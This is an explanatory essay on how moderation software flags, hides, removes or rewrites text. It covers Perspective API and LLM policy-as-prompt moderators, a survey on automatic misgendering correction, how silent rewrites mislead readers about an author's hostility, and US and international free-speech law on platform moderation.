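# When software should edit, flag or hide text, and when it should not

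## What can software do to a piece of text, and whose text is it?

Content moderation means deciding which material an online service shows, to whom, and in what form. Neumann, Turk and colleagues (2026) report in *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT* that moderation on almost all major social media platforms now begins with machine learning, while people mostly review edge cases and appeals or label examples for training. Similar software checks what AI models write before a user reads it. These systems are best known for removing text, but they can also mark it, make it harder to find or change its wording, and each intervention treats the author differently.

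Suppose a reader of a local news site writes to another commenter under an article about traffic: "Dana, you are a moron, and so is everyone who voted for this bus lane."

Flagging the comment marks it as a suspected problem and leaves the wording alone. If the flag goes only to a moderator's queue, Dana and everyone else can still read the insult while the comment awaits review. A label is a flag that readers see, perhaps a line above the comment warning that it may break the site's rule on insults. If the site hides the comment, readers see a grey bar in its place and can click to open it. Downranking leaves the comment open but moves it down the page, where only people who scroll that far will see it. Removal takes it off the site for everyone.

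Redaction and rewriting both change the sentence itself. Redaction blanks out part of it, as in "Dana, you are a [removed], and so is everyone who voted for this bus lane." Rewriting supplies new words, as in "Dana, I disagree with you and with everyone who voted for this bus lane." The new sentence is civil, but it appears under the name of someone who did not write it, which gives Dana a false impression of how courteous that person was.

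It matters a good deal who knows about the rewrite. An edit is silent if the site tells nobody about it, and disclosed if the site tells the people who see the comment. An offered edit is a suggestion that the author can accept or refuse before the comment is posted.

### About three dozen remedies

In May 2019 a doctored video slowed down footage of Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, so that she seemed drunk. YouTube removed it and Twitter left it up. Facebook kept it but warned people about to share it that fact-checkers had more to report. The law professor Eric Goldman opens *Content Moderation Remedies* (2021) with this case because most laws and most public argument allow for only two responses, removing content or leaving it up.

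Goldman lists about three dozen "remedies", each of which at least one service has used. Eight act on a single item of content. Six act on an account, for instance by suspending it or removing its verification badge. Eleven reduce visibility, including downranking and the shadowban, which leaves a post visible only to its author. Four concern money, such as withholding a video maker's earnings. The remaining seven vary, and include teaching users the rules and reporting them to the police.

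The eight content remedies let a service act on an item in different ways. It can remove the item permanently or suspend it temporarily. It can move the item to a new address, which wipes out its view count, comments and incoming links, as YouTube did with videos it believed spammers had promoted. It can edit or redact only the offending part. It can also put a warning screen in front of the item, show a warning on the same screen, place other views next to it, or close it to further comments.

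Editing and redacting share one entry in this list, but it is hard to see the examples under it as the same remedy. Ripoff Report, a consumer complaints site, cut statements from reviews when its arbitrators found them false. Backpage, a classified-ads site, allegedly edited prostitution ads to remove signs of illegality. If it did, the edits made the ads look lawful without changing what they advertised.

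Goldman's list also covers only what a service does after it has found a violation, so it leaves out warnings to someone who is still typing and flags that only refer text to a moderator for review.

### Disemvowelling

Disemvowelling, one of Goldman's examples of editing, means deleting the vowels from an offensive comment. The bus-lane comment would become "Dn, y r mrn, nd s s vryn wh vtd fr ths bs ln." The practice altered people's published words in plain view, and its users argued about it openly.

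The technique is mostly associated with Teresa Nielsen Hayden, who ran the blog Making Light. Boing Boing's *NYT on trolls* (2008) dates her first use of it to 2002. In moderation rules she posted on the blog, Nielsen Hayden (2005) wrote that telling people to ignore an unpleasant comment is useless because we automatically read whatever falls under our eyes. She said a moderator should therefore remove it quickly or at least make it hard to read. Henry Farrell (2004), in *Requests to the lazyweb*, praised the method for repelling trolls, since anyone patient could still read the comment but its author looked ridiculous. His one complaint was that longer harangues took a couple of minutes to do by hand, and he asked for a plugin.

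A programmer soon wrote a tool to automate disemvowelling, the removal of vowels from a post. In *How To Keep Hostile Jerks From Taking Over Your Online Community*, Cory Doctorow argued that the words hurt less when people had to read them slowly. He also passed on Nielsen Hayden's point that disemvowelling only part of a post shows everyone else what is unacceptable. When the blog Boing Boing brought back comments in 2007, it gave Nielsen Hayden a one-click disemvowelling tool, and several Gawker blogs announced plans for their own a year later. Techdirt's *Content Moderation Case Study* records that Boing Boing and others later dropped the practice, without any clear finding on whether it had worked.

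Disemvowelling, or deleting the vowels from a comment, adds no new opinion and leaves nearly all of the original recoverable, but it can still mislead readers about who made the edit. In a comment under Techdirt's account of the practice, a former contractor who says they handled appeals from banned Gawker commenters recalled not knowing at first that moderators were deleting the vowels. The contractor assumed these people had been banned for their annoying habit of writing without them. Readers will mistake a fluent rewrite for the author's own writing far more easily, because the edit is less conspicuous.

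Some people whose comments were disemvowelled also objected. The blog post *It’s Not Pharmacy Spam, It’s My Art, Damnit* quotes one who insisted that he still held the copyright in his comment and that turning it into gibberish was illegal. Whether or not he was right about the law, he had a grievance that deletion would not have caused, because the garbled comment still appeared under his name.

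### Four kinds of text

That grievance depends on the comment being published under a person's name. Software also works on drafts, on the copy of a post on one reader's screen, and on text that an AI model wrote.

| Text | Who wrote the words | Whose name is on them | Who can consent to a change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsent draft | The author | Nobody's yet; the author's once it is posted | The author, before anyone else reads it |
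| Published post | The author | The author's | The author, though the service can act without asking |
| One reader's copy | The author | The author's | That reader, for that screen only |
| Model output | An AI model, at a user's request | The model's or its maker's | The maker, within what the user asked for |

A draft is the easiest case because the author is still writing it. Coral's *Toxic Comments* describes an older version of Coral's comment software for news sites, which sent each comment to a classifier called Perspective API for a score between 0 and 1 before posting it. If the score was above 0.8, the default threshold, the software warned the commenter and let them revise the comment. A revised comment that scored below the threshold was posted as normal. One that still scored above it went to a moderator for a decision, but neither the moderator nor the software rewrote it.

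Other people may already have read, answered or quoted a published post, so changing its wording also changes what their replies seem to mean. Some systems, such as chat rephrasing on the games platform Roblox, act after the author presses send and before anyone else reads the message.

A reader-side filter changes or hides text without the author's agreement, but only in the copy seen by the reader who chose the filter. For example, Jigsaw, the Google unit that built Perspective, lists an experimental browser extension that lets people set how much toxicity they want to see in comments. Hiding a comment this way seems close to looking away from it. Rewriting it is more awkward, because the reader may forget that the filter is on and judge the author by the filter's wording.

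Model output has no human author whose opinion a change could misstate. A company that corrects or blocks its own model's answer is editing its own product, although the user who asked the question has an interest in knowing that something is missing. If the user pastes the answer into a comment box under their own name, it becomes the user's draft, and then their post once they publish it. A letter that a user gives a model for spelling corrections remains the user's text.

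One classifier can serve all of these. Jigsaw's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* suggests using the same score to give commenters feedback, help moderators review comments, and help readers filter them. AI developers have used the classifier for the remaining case. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) counts 61 papers that relied on it to evaluate language models. So we can know what a tool detects and still know very little about whose words it will change.

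### How a system decides

The simplest method is a word list. The software searches for the strings of letters on the list and acts when it finds one. A list with "moron" on it catches the bus-lane comment, but it also catches "he called me a moron" and misses "m0ron". A crude list will find "butt" inside "butter". However, a list does give the exact location of each match, so the software can blank out or replace the word.

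A classifier instead learns from thousands of texts that people have labelled acceptable or not under some policy. Training finds the features that distinguish the two groups. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) points out that the classifier is not given the policy itself and has to infer it from the labels. Changing the policy therefore means retraining the classifier.

The classifier returns a score, and someone has to choose the threshold above which the system acts. If the bus-lane comment scored 0.84, Coral's default would trigger a warning, while a site that had set the threshold at 0.9 would publish the comment without one. Hartmann and colleagues dispute reading 0.84 as "84% toxic" or as an 84% chance that the comment is abusive, although Coral's documentation calls the score a probability. Jigsaw normalised the scores against a set of texts that was half toxic and half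 not, which resembles no real comment section, and the score measures neither how severe an insult is nor how many people would object to it. Hartmann and colleagues add that Perspective scored each text in isolation, so two old friends trading insults would get the same score as two strangers.

This matters beyond Perspective itself, which handled 500 million requests a day at its peak and which Hartmann and colleagues call the de facto standard for measuring toxicity. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives 31 December 2026 as Perspective's last day. Some forums have already switched to large language models, AI systems that can classify text as well as write it. In the support thread *Discourse Google Perspective API*, a reply on behalf of the forum software Discourse describes customers using a language-model feature that does the same work and adapts to each community.

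A language model takes the written policy as input along with the text. *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* (2025) formally defines the task as estimating the probability that a piece of content violates a given policy. The prompt combines an instruction, the policy and the content. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, released in October 2025, takes a policy and a text and returns a verdict with its reasoning. A site that decided to tolerate "moron" but not threats could make that change by editing one sentence of its policy.

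Neumann and colleagues call this "policy-as-prompt" and doubt that sites can rely on it heavily. The model developer's instructions take priority over the site's policy, and commenters can try to insert their own instructions into the text under review. They conclude that language models should only assist human decisions. They base their argument on earlier research and ran no new tests, but OpenAI also acknowledges limits. When it released its policy-reading model, it said that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good examples could still outperform it, and that the model was too slow and costly to run on everything. For some subjects, OpenAI therefore uses small, fast classifiers to select content for a reasoning model to examine.

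Newer designs try to get both. In *Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation*, Mazzoni and Failla (2026) tested two models, Jev and Laya, that read written rules and past decisions but return a fixed choice with a probability, as a classifier does. For most tests they supplied the five most similar earlier cases. These generally helped Jev choose the exact rule a post had broken. They often made Laya only more or less likely to find violations, not better at telling violations from acceptable posts. Mazzoni and Failla also checked whether a system could act alone when a model's confidence was 0.8 or more and leave the rest to people. Jev's confidence was a usable guide in several settings, though it was not consistently calibrated, and Laya's was less useful.

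All of these methods make mistakes. A false positive is an acceptable text that the system wrongly treats as a violation, such as the complaint "he called me a moron". Precision is the share of flagged texts that are real violations. Recall is the share of real violations that the system flags. Lowering the threshold generally flags more real violations but also more acceptable texts. That can be sensible when a second check follows, which is why OpenAI tunes its small first-stage classifiers for high recall.

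The harm a false positive does depends on what the software does next. If Coral's software wrongly warned a commenter, she could keep her wording and wait for a moderator to read it. If the software silently rewrote her comment instead, she would not know to object, and people would be replying to a sentence she never wrote.

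## What do targeted people want from automatic correction, and how can it mislead them?

Misgendering means referring to a person with words that do not match the gender they identify with, such as calling a man "she". Software that knows someone's pronouns can often correct this by swapping one word without changing the rest of the sentence. In a small survey, many of the people targeted by misgendering welcomed automatic correction, but less so for social media posts. One of their worries applies to almost any software that improves a hostile person's wording.

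### A survey of 33 people

In *MISGENDERMENDER*, Hossain, Dev and Singh (2024) surveyed 33 adults in the United States who identified as non-cisgender (their gender differs from the one assigned at birth) or had ever changed the gendered words they use for themselves. They recruited through Queer in AI, the International Society of Non-binary Scientists and social media, and collected answers anonymously online. Twenty-seven respondents described themselves as non-binary and seven as transgender women, with some overlap. Thirty-one used "they" and only two used "he".

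The survey asked about misgendering in social media, news articles, biographies and AI-generated text. Respondents ticked where they had encountered it, and where they would want software to flag it, correct it automatically, or hide or delete it. They could also explain their choices in their own words.

Most participants had seen misgendering on social media, and about a quarter had seen it in the other kinds of text. More than three quarters wanted software to detect it everywhere. About two thirds wanted automatic correction in news articles, biographies and AI-generated text, but only half wanted it on social media, where hiding or deleting the post was slightly more popular.

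The written comments help explain the drop. Some respondents wanted only detection, so they could interpret the text themselves. Some would correct honest mistakes but hide misgendering meant as a political point. Others would allow correction only in official texts, or only in AI-written text. Some thought editing people's posts could violate their right to free speech.

Respondents also worried that such a system could harm the people it was meant to help. Someone may use one set of pronouns among friends and another elsewhere, so a correction in the wrong place could out them. The software would need a record of people's pronouns, which others could use to find and target them. Correcting people who misgender others on purpose might also create "a mistaken perception of safety and allyship".

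Thirty-three people is a very small sample. The difference between two thirds and a half is five or six respondents, and even a random sample of this size would have a margin of error of about 17 percentage points for a result of 50%. This sample was not random, and two of the recruitment channels were networks of researchers. Hossain and colleagues consider it too small for statistically significant findings and used it mainly to collect a range of views. The question about automatic correction also did not specify whether anyone would know about the correction, so it is unclear how many supporters had a silent edit in mind.

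Hossain and colleagues turned the answers into a rule for the test dataset they built next. Under this rule, software should detect misgendering in both social media posts and model output, but correct it only in model output.

This rule is based on the respondents' objections, which concerned free speech, the risk of censoring gender-diverse people, the wish to interpret even offensive posts for oneself, and mistaken allyship. The vote count alone would not support the rule, since half of the respondents wanted correction on social media and slightly more wanted hiding. Relying on the objections seems sensible because an objection can be right even if only one person raises it, while 33 answers are too few to show how common a view is.

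Most of these objections don't apply to correcting a model's output. In one of the dataset's examples, a model writes "her" about the actor Elliot Page, who uses "he" and "they". Correcting that pronoun doesn't hide anyone's hostility, because it doesn't express a person's attitude. The error is still evidence about the model, and some respondents wanted openness about how language models misgender people. A developer could correct the answers and also publish the model's error rates.

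### What other targets think of softened insults

People in groups that attract a lot of abuse tend to ask for more moderation. In *Whose Judgments Count?*, a 2026 study of crowdsourced moderation, participants judged identical comments. The predicted probability of asking for removal was 0.39 for Asian participants, 0.35 for Black participants and 0.33 for Hispanic participants. For lesbian, gay and bisexual participants it was 0.33, only slightly higher than the 0.31 for everyone else. Women asked for removal more often than men, although they found the comments no more toxic.

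However, people who want a comment gone may not want a nicer version of it. In *Ignorance is not Bliss*, Heung, Jiang and colleagues (2025) showed 23 disabled social media users several designs for a filter. The sample comment contained slurs and accused the user of faking a disability. In one design, AI rephrased the comment. In the others, a warning covered it, labeled either with only the word "ableism" (prejudice against disabled people) or with the type of ableism too. Users could click through to the original in every design.

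Most participants initially reacted negatively to the rephrasing. One said that it "feels fake" and that they would rather know the real words so that they could report them. Others found it patronising to be handed the "nice version" of hate, and one called the result "diet ableism". Several saw little point in softening an insult for its target while everyone else could still read the original. Some thought the rewrite would be more useful to the harasser, as a lesson.

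Most preferred the warnings, because they could decide whether to look depending on how they felt that day. In *Take the Power Back* (2026), Luther, Heuer and colleagues put three rounds of questions to forty activists in Germany who had experienced hate speech. The activists had similar priorities, and valued being able to see what a filter had done and reverse it. Users of the prototype filter in *What If Moderation Didn't Mean Suppression?* (2025) could also ask for warnings instead of rewrites.

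### How correction makes a hostile author look friendly

A writer's wording is evidence of their attitude. People who are hostile to trans people presumably misgender them more often than friendly people do, so a trans reader has some reason to relax on seeing the right pronoun and to be careful on seeing the wrong one. The evidence is imperfect, since friends make mistakes and hostile people can be polite when it suits them.

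If software replaces every wrong pronoun with the right one, messages from hostile and friendly authors will contain the same pronouns, and readers can no longer use them to tell the authors apart. A reader who does not know about the software will still treat a correct pronoun as evidence that the author is friendly. This creates a false sense of allyship when the software has corrected a hostile author's wording.

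An invented example shows how large the mistake could be. Suppose 1,000 people each write one message about a trans man called Sam. One hundred of them are hostile and misgender him 80% of the time. The other 900 mean well but misgender him by accident 5% of the time. Then 80 hostile authors and 45 well-meaning ones misgender Sam, while 20 hostile and 855 well-meaning authors gender him correctly.

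If nobody edits the messages, Sam can work out the chance that a correct message came from a hostile author:

P(hostile | correct) = (0.10 × 0.20) / (0.10 × 0.20 + 0.90 × 0.95) = 0.020 / 0.875 ≈ 2.3%

For a message that misgenders him, the chance is 80 out of 125, or 64%.

Under silent correction, all 1,000 messages look correct, and hostile people wrote 100 of them. The chance that a message came from a hostile person is therefore 10%, the same as before Sam read anything. If he doesn't know about the software, he will still infer 2.3% and expect about 23 hostile authors among the thousand instead of 100.

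| What the site does | What Sam sees | Actual chance that the author is hostile | What Sam infers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves messages alone | Correct wording | 2.3% | 2.3% |
| Leaves messages alone | Misgendering | 64% | 64% |
| Corrects silently | Correct wording | 10% | 2.3% if unaware, 10% if aware |
| Corrects with a notice | Correct wording, no notice | 2.3% | 2.3% |
| Corrects with a notice | Correct wording and "corrected" | 64% | 64% |

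Silent correction also hurts friendly authors. Once Sam learns that the site does it, he has to put everyone at 10%, including the 855 people who got his pronoun right on their own and now can't show it.

How much Sam loses depends on how well wording separates hostile writers from well-meaning ones. If well-meaning people used the wrong pronoun 40% of the time, as they might soon after someone changes pronouns, a wrong pronoun would imply only an 18% chance of hostility, so Sam would lose less by not seeing it.

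### Do readers allow for the software?

The 2.3% in the example is based on the assumption that Sam takes a corrected message at face value. An experiment in *Blissful (A)Ignorance* (Zhu and Molnar, 2025) suggests that this is realistic. Zhu and Molnar asked 647 Americans to imagine an email from someone called Alex, such as a thank-you note or a job application. They told some participants that Alex had written it, some that AI had written all of it, and some that it could be either. They told the rest nothing about AI. Everyone then rated Alex on ten traits, including friendliness and sincerity.

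On a standardised scale, Alex averaged 0.39 when presented as a human writer and −0.94 when presented as someone who had used AI. When Zhu and Molnar said nothing about AI, the average was 0.43, statistically indistinguishable from the human case. Nearly half the participants (46%) had themselves used a chatbot for a message to someone else in the previous two weeks.

Participants who were told that the email could have been written by a person or by AI gave Alex 0.13. Zhu and Molnar calculate that this fits a belief that the chance of AI authorship was about 19%. If Sam gave silent correction the same 19% chance, he would put the chance of hostility at about 4%, still well below the true 10%. The 19% comes from a rather different situation, but the result suggests that a vague awareness of such software would not protect him much.

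Readers also can't reliably spot the edits. In *Perceived Trust and Transparency in AI-Altered vs. Human-Written LinkedIn Posts* (Joos, Bouleimen and colleagues, 2026), 214 people judged real posts and versions that AI had refined. Only 49% of their judgments were correct, and they took the altered posts for human work about as often as for AI work. The alteration changed average trust by only 0.016 points on a five-point scale.

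In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026), people in the UK wrote paragraphs about political questions and then received an AI version, which they could edit until it reflected their opinion. On a 100-point scale, readers who did not know about the AI rated the same writers 4.5 points friendlier and 3.7 points less angry when they read the AI-assisted text.

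Those shifts are modest, but AI assistance also affected what readers did with real money. In another experiment, 802 readers each had 20p and could send any part of it to a paragraph's author. They knew that the author would receive three times what they sent and could choose how much to return. Readers sent 1.56p more to AI-assisted writers. The extra was 0.58p where AI had barely changed how the writer came across, and 2.49p where it had changed this a lot. Rewording a paragraph does not make its author more likely to return the money, so this looks like misplaced trust. The added trust need not come from friendliness alone, because the measure of change combined 20 ratings, including clarity and confidence.

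The two results can be reconciled. Professional posts on LinkedIn are usually polite already, so software has less anger to soften than in a political argument. Röttger and colleagues also found little extra trust where the AI had changed little, and Joos and colleagues used only six original posts.

In live conversation, readers may suspect the wrong people. Hohenstein, Kizilcec and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial intelligence in communication impacts language and social relationships*, had 219 pairs of people discuss a policy issue by chat, and offered some of them "smart replies", short answers they could send with a click. People rated their partners as more cooperative, and felt closer to them, when the partners actually used more of these replies. They gave lower ratings when they thought a partner was using them. Suspicion and actual use were only weakly correlated, at 0.22. The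 link between suspicion and lower ratings is only a correlation, so people may have suspected partners of using the replies because they already disliked them.

People's reactions to learning that AI helped with a text vary a good deal. Participants in *Understanding Reader Perception Shifts upon Disclosure of AI Authorship* (2025) often saw extensive use as laziness, and judged it more harshly as the disclosed share rose. Judging by its title, *AI Does Not Alter Perceptions of Text Messages* (2024) found no such effect among people who merely believed that AI might have helped. Most interviewees in *From Content to Strategy* (2026) took a partner's use of AI as a sign of effort. One almost cried when she learned that her mother had asked AI how to talk to her.

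It would be a mistake to apply that last reaction to automatic correction, because the mother sought help to get closer to her daughter. An author whose pronouns a platform fixes has made no effort and may not know about the change. None of these experiments showed a targeted person a hostile author's corrected message, so they support the separate steps of the allyship argument but don't test the argument as a whole.

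### Would a notice be enough?

In the example, a "corrected" notice solves the problem completely, because Sam sees the right pronoun and is as wary of the author as if he had read the original. Real notices would work less well, partly because of what they leave out.

In *Explaining the Reputational Risks of AI-Mediated Communication*, Khadpe, Wenzel and colleagues (2025) tested a general notice that AI had helped to write parts of a message, in two studies with 399 people. Participants imagined receiving a message, such as an apology or one blaming them for a failed event, and some of the messages carried the notice. When it was present, participants took an apology as weaker evidence that the sender was warm, and blame as weaker evidence that the sender was cold. In the second study, the notice made people who thanked or apologised seem less warm, but not people who bragged or blamed.

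A vague label can make people discount everything, good and bad. If a site put the same "edited" label on spelling fixes and corrected insults, Sam would learn very little from it. The label would have to specify what kind of thing the software had changed.

Even the notice "pronoun corrected" would look the same whether the author had written an absent-minded "she" or a sneering "SHE" in capitals. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that half of the 80 hostile authors who misgendered Sam taunted him openly and that none of the well-meaning authors did. If Sam read the originals, he could tell that those 40 were hostile, and he would estimate a 47% chance that any one of the other 85 was. From the notices alone, he would have to estimate a 64% chance for each of the 125. He would then judge the people who slipped too harshly and the people who taunted him too kindly. A link to the original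 would fix this, although the edit would then work much like hiding, with the author's words one click away.

A notice can also be wrong. GPT-4 did best in the 2024 detection tests by Hossain and colleagues, but only about 54% of the X posts it flagged misgendered anyone. A notice on any of the others would wrongly accuse the writer of misgendering someone.

Suggesting a correction to the author before the message is sent may work better. Some survey respondents wanted a tool that suggests the right pronoun while someone is typing, as a grammar checker would. Suppose that 90% of the authors who used the wrong pronoun by mistake accept the suggestion, but only 10% of the hostile ones do. The number of messages misgendering Sam would fall from 125 to about 77. Hostile authors would have written 94% of those 77, so a wrong pronoun would be better evidence of hostility. A message with the right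 pronoun would have a 3% chance of coming from a hostile author.

Participants in *Key to Kindness* (2024), a study of a phone keyboard that prompts people to reconsider toxic messages, reasoned similarly. They thought an offensive message might look more intentional if the sender had probably ignored a prompt. One of them also worried that people would no longer show their "true" selves. That worry would be justified if hostile writers accepted suggestions as readily as everyone else, because readers could then learn no more from the corrected pronoun than they could under silent correction.

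It also matters how much the software offers to change. Suggesting a pronoun fixes one word, but suggesting a warmer paragraph can change how the writer comes across, even with their consent. In the study by Röttger and colleagues, writers approved the AI's paragraphs and edited them only 23% of the time, and readers still came away with a friendlier impression.

### When the hidden text is a threat

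A target who doesn't see a threat may fail to take precautions. In focus groups run by Heung and colleagues, one disabled user said that somebody, whether the police or anyone else, should hear about a serious threat. Another disliked reading hate speech but said that filtering it out automatically would leave them unaware of potential dangers. Several content creators wanted to know about rumours on their own pages so they could answer them.

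Tune, an experimental browser extension from Google, filters comments by toxicity. Heung and colleagues note that Google does not recommend it to people who are being harassed, because they may need to see threats to stay safe. This limitation is awkward because they are presumably the people who would most like a rest from their comments.

If software silently rewrote "I know where you live" as "I disagree with you", the target would lose both the warning and the words to show the police. Hiding the message behind a grey bar would show that something was there, but a target who never opens grey bars could not tell a threat from the usual insults. A label reading "possible threat" would warn the target without showing the wording. Heung and colleagues recommend notifying users about threats to their physical safety instead of hiding those threats. Such a system could keep the original message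 as evidence and, if the user wished, alert a friend who had agreed to read these messages.

### Is it worth losing the information?

A couple of focus group participants wanted to switch off all hate. Others expected that curiosity would make them click a "view original comment" button, and a couple of them wanted the button removed. Even a label can hurt. One woman said that on a bad day she would not want to know that a hidden comment had accused her of faking her disability. All 23 participants had blocked harassers, which brought some of them relief, although it also meant not seeing what the harassers said next.

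This is a serious reply to the allyship argument. Knowing who is hostile is useful mainly if you would act on it. If Sam is reading hundreds of comments from strangers under a popular video, he will probably never meet any of them. Being wrong about 77 of them would matter little, but reading 125 insults could ruin his evening. If the messages come from colleagues or people in a local club, he may be deciding whom to confide in, and mistaking one hostile person for an ally could do him real harm.

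There is also a case for correcting the text for everyone. Misgendering can spread a person's former name or reveal that they are trans, and a filter on Sam's own screen doesn't change what other people read. Some of the disabled users also wanted filters to apply to everyone's view, because hate that stayed visible could hurt others or escalate.

But none of this requires rewriting a hostile person's message to sound friendly. Hiding the message also spares Sam the insult, without making him think its author was nice to him. If he chooses to have such messages disappear without even a grey bar, the correct messages he still sees are what their authors wrote, and the 2.3% in the example remains accurate for each of them.

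The same problem arises when one person writes often. If a filter hides eight of a man's ten messages without telling Sam, Sam will see only the two polite ones and may mistake the man for a friend. A small count of hidden messages beside the man's name would let Sam know about them without making him read them.

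## What does freedom of expression protect when software changes or hides text?

Some respondents in the 2024 survey on misgendering thought that editing posts could violate the writers' right to free speech. The person who wrote a post, the people who might read it and the platform that carries it all have an interest in what happens to it. An edit can serve one of them and harm another, and their legal positions are very different.

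### Author, audience and platform

An author has an interest in speaking and in not having other people's words published under her name. A platform can violate the second interest without silencing her. Her audience has an interest in receiving what she said. An Oversight Board decision in the CYRILLA database of digital rights law quotes a treaty that protects the freedom to "seek, receive and impart" ideas. The platform has an interest in choosing what it carries, much as a newspaper chooses which letters to print.

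Applied to the comment that calls Dana and everyone who voted for a bus lane a moron, the main interventions compare as follows.

| Intervention | Author | Audience | Platform |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove | Loses these readers, but nobody credits her with words she didn't write | Cannot read the comment | Carries only what it accepts |
| Hide | Loses the readers who don't click | Can read the original by choosing to | Keeps the insult out of the default view |
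| Rewrite silently | Keeps her readers, under wording she didn't choose | Learns that she opposes the lane, but gets a false idea of how she said so | Gets a civil page that misquotes its user |
| Rewrite, with a notice and the original one click away | Keeps her readers, some of whom see only the new wording | Knows about the edit and can check it | Gets a civil page without deceiving anyone |

### Can a rewrite be worse than removal?

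Rewriting a comment looks better than deleting it if we only count how much of the message survives. Dana can still learn that the commenter objects if she reads "I disagree with you and with everyone who voted for this bus lane", but not if the comment is deleted. Many commenters would probably give up the word "moron" to keep the rest.

Suppose a resident writes "The council lied about what this bus lane costs", and the software silently changes it to "I have some concerns about what this bus lane costs." Most of the words are the same, but the accusation is gone. A neighbour who heard her make it at a public meeting may think she has backed down. If the software had deleted the comment instead, she could have made the accusation elsewhere, and nobody would have had reason to think she had changed her mind.

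Platforms make a similar complaint on their own behalf. In November 2026 NetChoice, a trade association whose members include Facebook and YouTube, sued New York over a law that would make websites display warnings written by the state. Foster (2026), in *NetChoice Sues New York*, describes this as forcing the services to act as the state's mouthpieces. The companies could still say whatever else they liked, but they object to having to publish the state's words. An author whose comment a platform rewrites has much the same objection. Hers may be stronger, because readers might recognise an official warning as the state's but would think she wrote the platform's version.

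A rewrite can be worse than removal if it gives the author a view or tone she would reject and readers can't tell that the text was changed. Fixing her spelling doesn't do this, and neither does a clearly marked edit with the original beside it, although she may still dislike the edit.

### The First Amendment restricts governments

The First Amendment restricts the government, so a private company like Facebook does not violate it by deleting a post, although people often say it does. If a town council ran the local news site and deleted comments against a bus lane, the commenters could bring a First Amendment claim. They could not bring one against a private company that did the same, though they might have other legal claims.

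The company can, however, rely on the First Amendment if the government tries to control what it publishes. In 2021 Florida and Texas passed laws to limit moderation by large platforms. Florida's law banned them from downranking posts by or about political candidates, among other things. The Texas law applied to platforms with more than 50 million monthly users and barred them from removing, demoting or labelling a post because of its viewpoint. NetChoice and another trade association sued both states.

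One federal appeals court found that most of Florida's restrictions were probably unconstitutional. Another sided with Texas, holding that the platforms' moderation was not speech. In *Moody v. NetChoice, LLC* (2024), the U.S. Supreme Court set aside both decisions. The trade associations had challenged each law as a whole, so the lower courts needed to work out everything the laws covered, perhaps including direct messages and customer reviews, and then weigh the unconstitutional applications against the legitimate ones, but neither court had done this.

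Five justices also explained how the First Amendment applies to Facebook's News Feed and YouTube's homepage, relying on older cases about people who compile what others say. The Court held in 1974 that Florida could not make a newspaper print replies from candidates it had criticised, and in 1995 that Massachusetts could not make the organisers of a St. Patrick's Day parade admit a gay and lesbian group. But it allowed a law that required law schools to host military recruiters, because a school expresses nothing by hosting a job interview.

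The majority thought the main feeds resembled the newspaper and the parade. Facebook and YouTube remove, label or demote posts under their own rules about what they disfavour. Their acceptance of nearly everything else made no difference, since the parade organisers had also turned away very few groups. Texas said it was preventing viewpoint discrimination, but the majority replied that the Court uses this phrase for something governments must not do, whereas Texas was trying to stop private companies from deciding which views to convey.

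The U.S. Supreme Court's decision does not settle whether a platform may rewrite a user's words. The Court mentioned altering posts when it described moderation, but its detailed discussion was about selecting, ranking, labelling and removing them. The dispute was also between platforms and states, and no author was complaining about an edit. A newspaper's right to refuse a letter doesn't obviously include a right to change the letter and print it under the writer's name.

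Commentators disagree about how much the ruling protects. Goldman (2024) called the majority opinion "a rousing celebration of the First Amendment online". McBrien (2024) argued in *In NetChoice Cases, Supreme Court Labels a Surprisingly Narrow Class* that the ruling protects only curation that enforces a platform's own content guidelines. The majority did not rule on feeds that respond solely to users' behaviour, which supports McBrien's reading. But a site that removes insults under a published rule has a good claim to protection on either view.

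Justice Amy Coney Barrett, who joined the majority, raised a harder case, in which a platform's owners ask an AI tool to remove "hateful" content and a large language model decides what is hateful. She asked whether a human being has then made an expressive choice. The argument that a human has done so is presumably stronger if the platform gives the model its own detailed policy instead of just the word "hateful."

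The Florida case then went back to a trial judge, who addressed part of this problem in June 2026 in *Order Denying Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Florida, 2026). Florida argued that algorithms choose what users see without human involvement. The judge disagreed because people adopt the standards and set up the algorithms that apply them. The judge held that the First Amendment covers feeds that combine human judgment with algorithms or AI, but thought that a platform that mainly shows people whatever keeps them engaged might be open to more regulation. Neither side won outright, and Atkins (2026) reported in *Free Speech Fight Over Fla. Social Media Law Goes To Trial* that the judge had sent the dispute to a September trial without a jury.

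Other rulings in 2026 were mixed. *A Win for Social Media Platforms in Texas* (Calvert, 2026) describes a July decision that blocked a Texas law requiring platforms to monitor and filter content. In October an appeals court let Florida enforce a ban on social media accounts for children under 14. The court thought that this law affects speech but is probably content-neutral (The Free Speech Center, *Fla. wins key ruling allowing it to enforce law*, 2026). States can therefore regulate platforms, but they will struggle to defend a law whose purpose is to change the mix of opinions in a feed.

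### The Article 19 test

We can learn a good deal from these cases about platforms' rights against the state, but very little about how a platform ought to treat an author. International human rights law is more useful on that second question. Article 19 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, the treaty quoted earlier, protects freedom of expression and allows a state to restrict it only under three conditions. The Oversight Board, which reviews moderation decisions by Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, sets them out in *Gender Identity Debate Videos* (2025).

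Legality means the rule must be public and clear enough for people to know what it forbids, and must not give its enforcers unlimited discretion. The restriction must also have a legitimate aim, such as protecting the rights of others. Necessity and proportionality require that the restriction can achieve this aim, that no less intrusive measure would, and that the interest it protects is important enough to justify how much it limits expression.

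The treaty binds states, and it reached Facebook through softer commitments. Under the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, companies should respect human rights, and Meta adopted those principles in its human rights policy. In 2019 the UN's Special Rapporteur on freedom of expression, an independent expert, wrote that companies don't have governments' obligations but have enough impact that they should assess the same kind of questions. According to the Human Rights Defenders blog, the Board's charter requires it to apply Meta's rules in light of human rights norms on free expression. The charter also makes the Board's rulings on individual posts binding on Meta, but not its wider recommendations.

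Companies may still have stricter rules than a state could. The Future of Free Speech (2024), a group that campaigns for free expression, quotes the Special Rapporteur's view that the scale of the problem may lead companies to restrict hateful speech even without a clear link to harm. They should then explain in advance how their rules differ from international standards, and show that their actions are necessary and proportionate.

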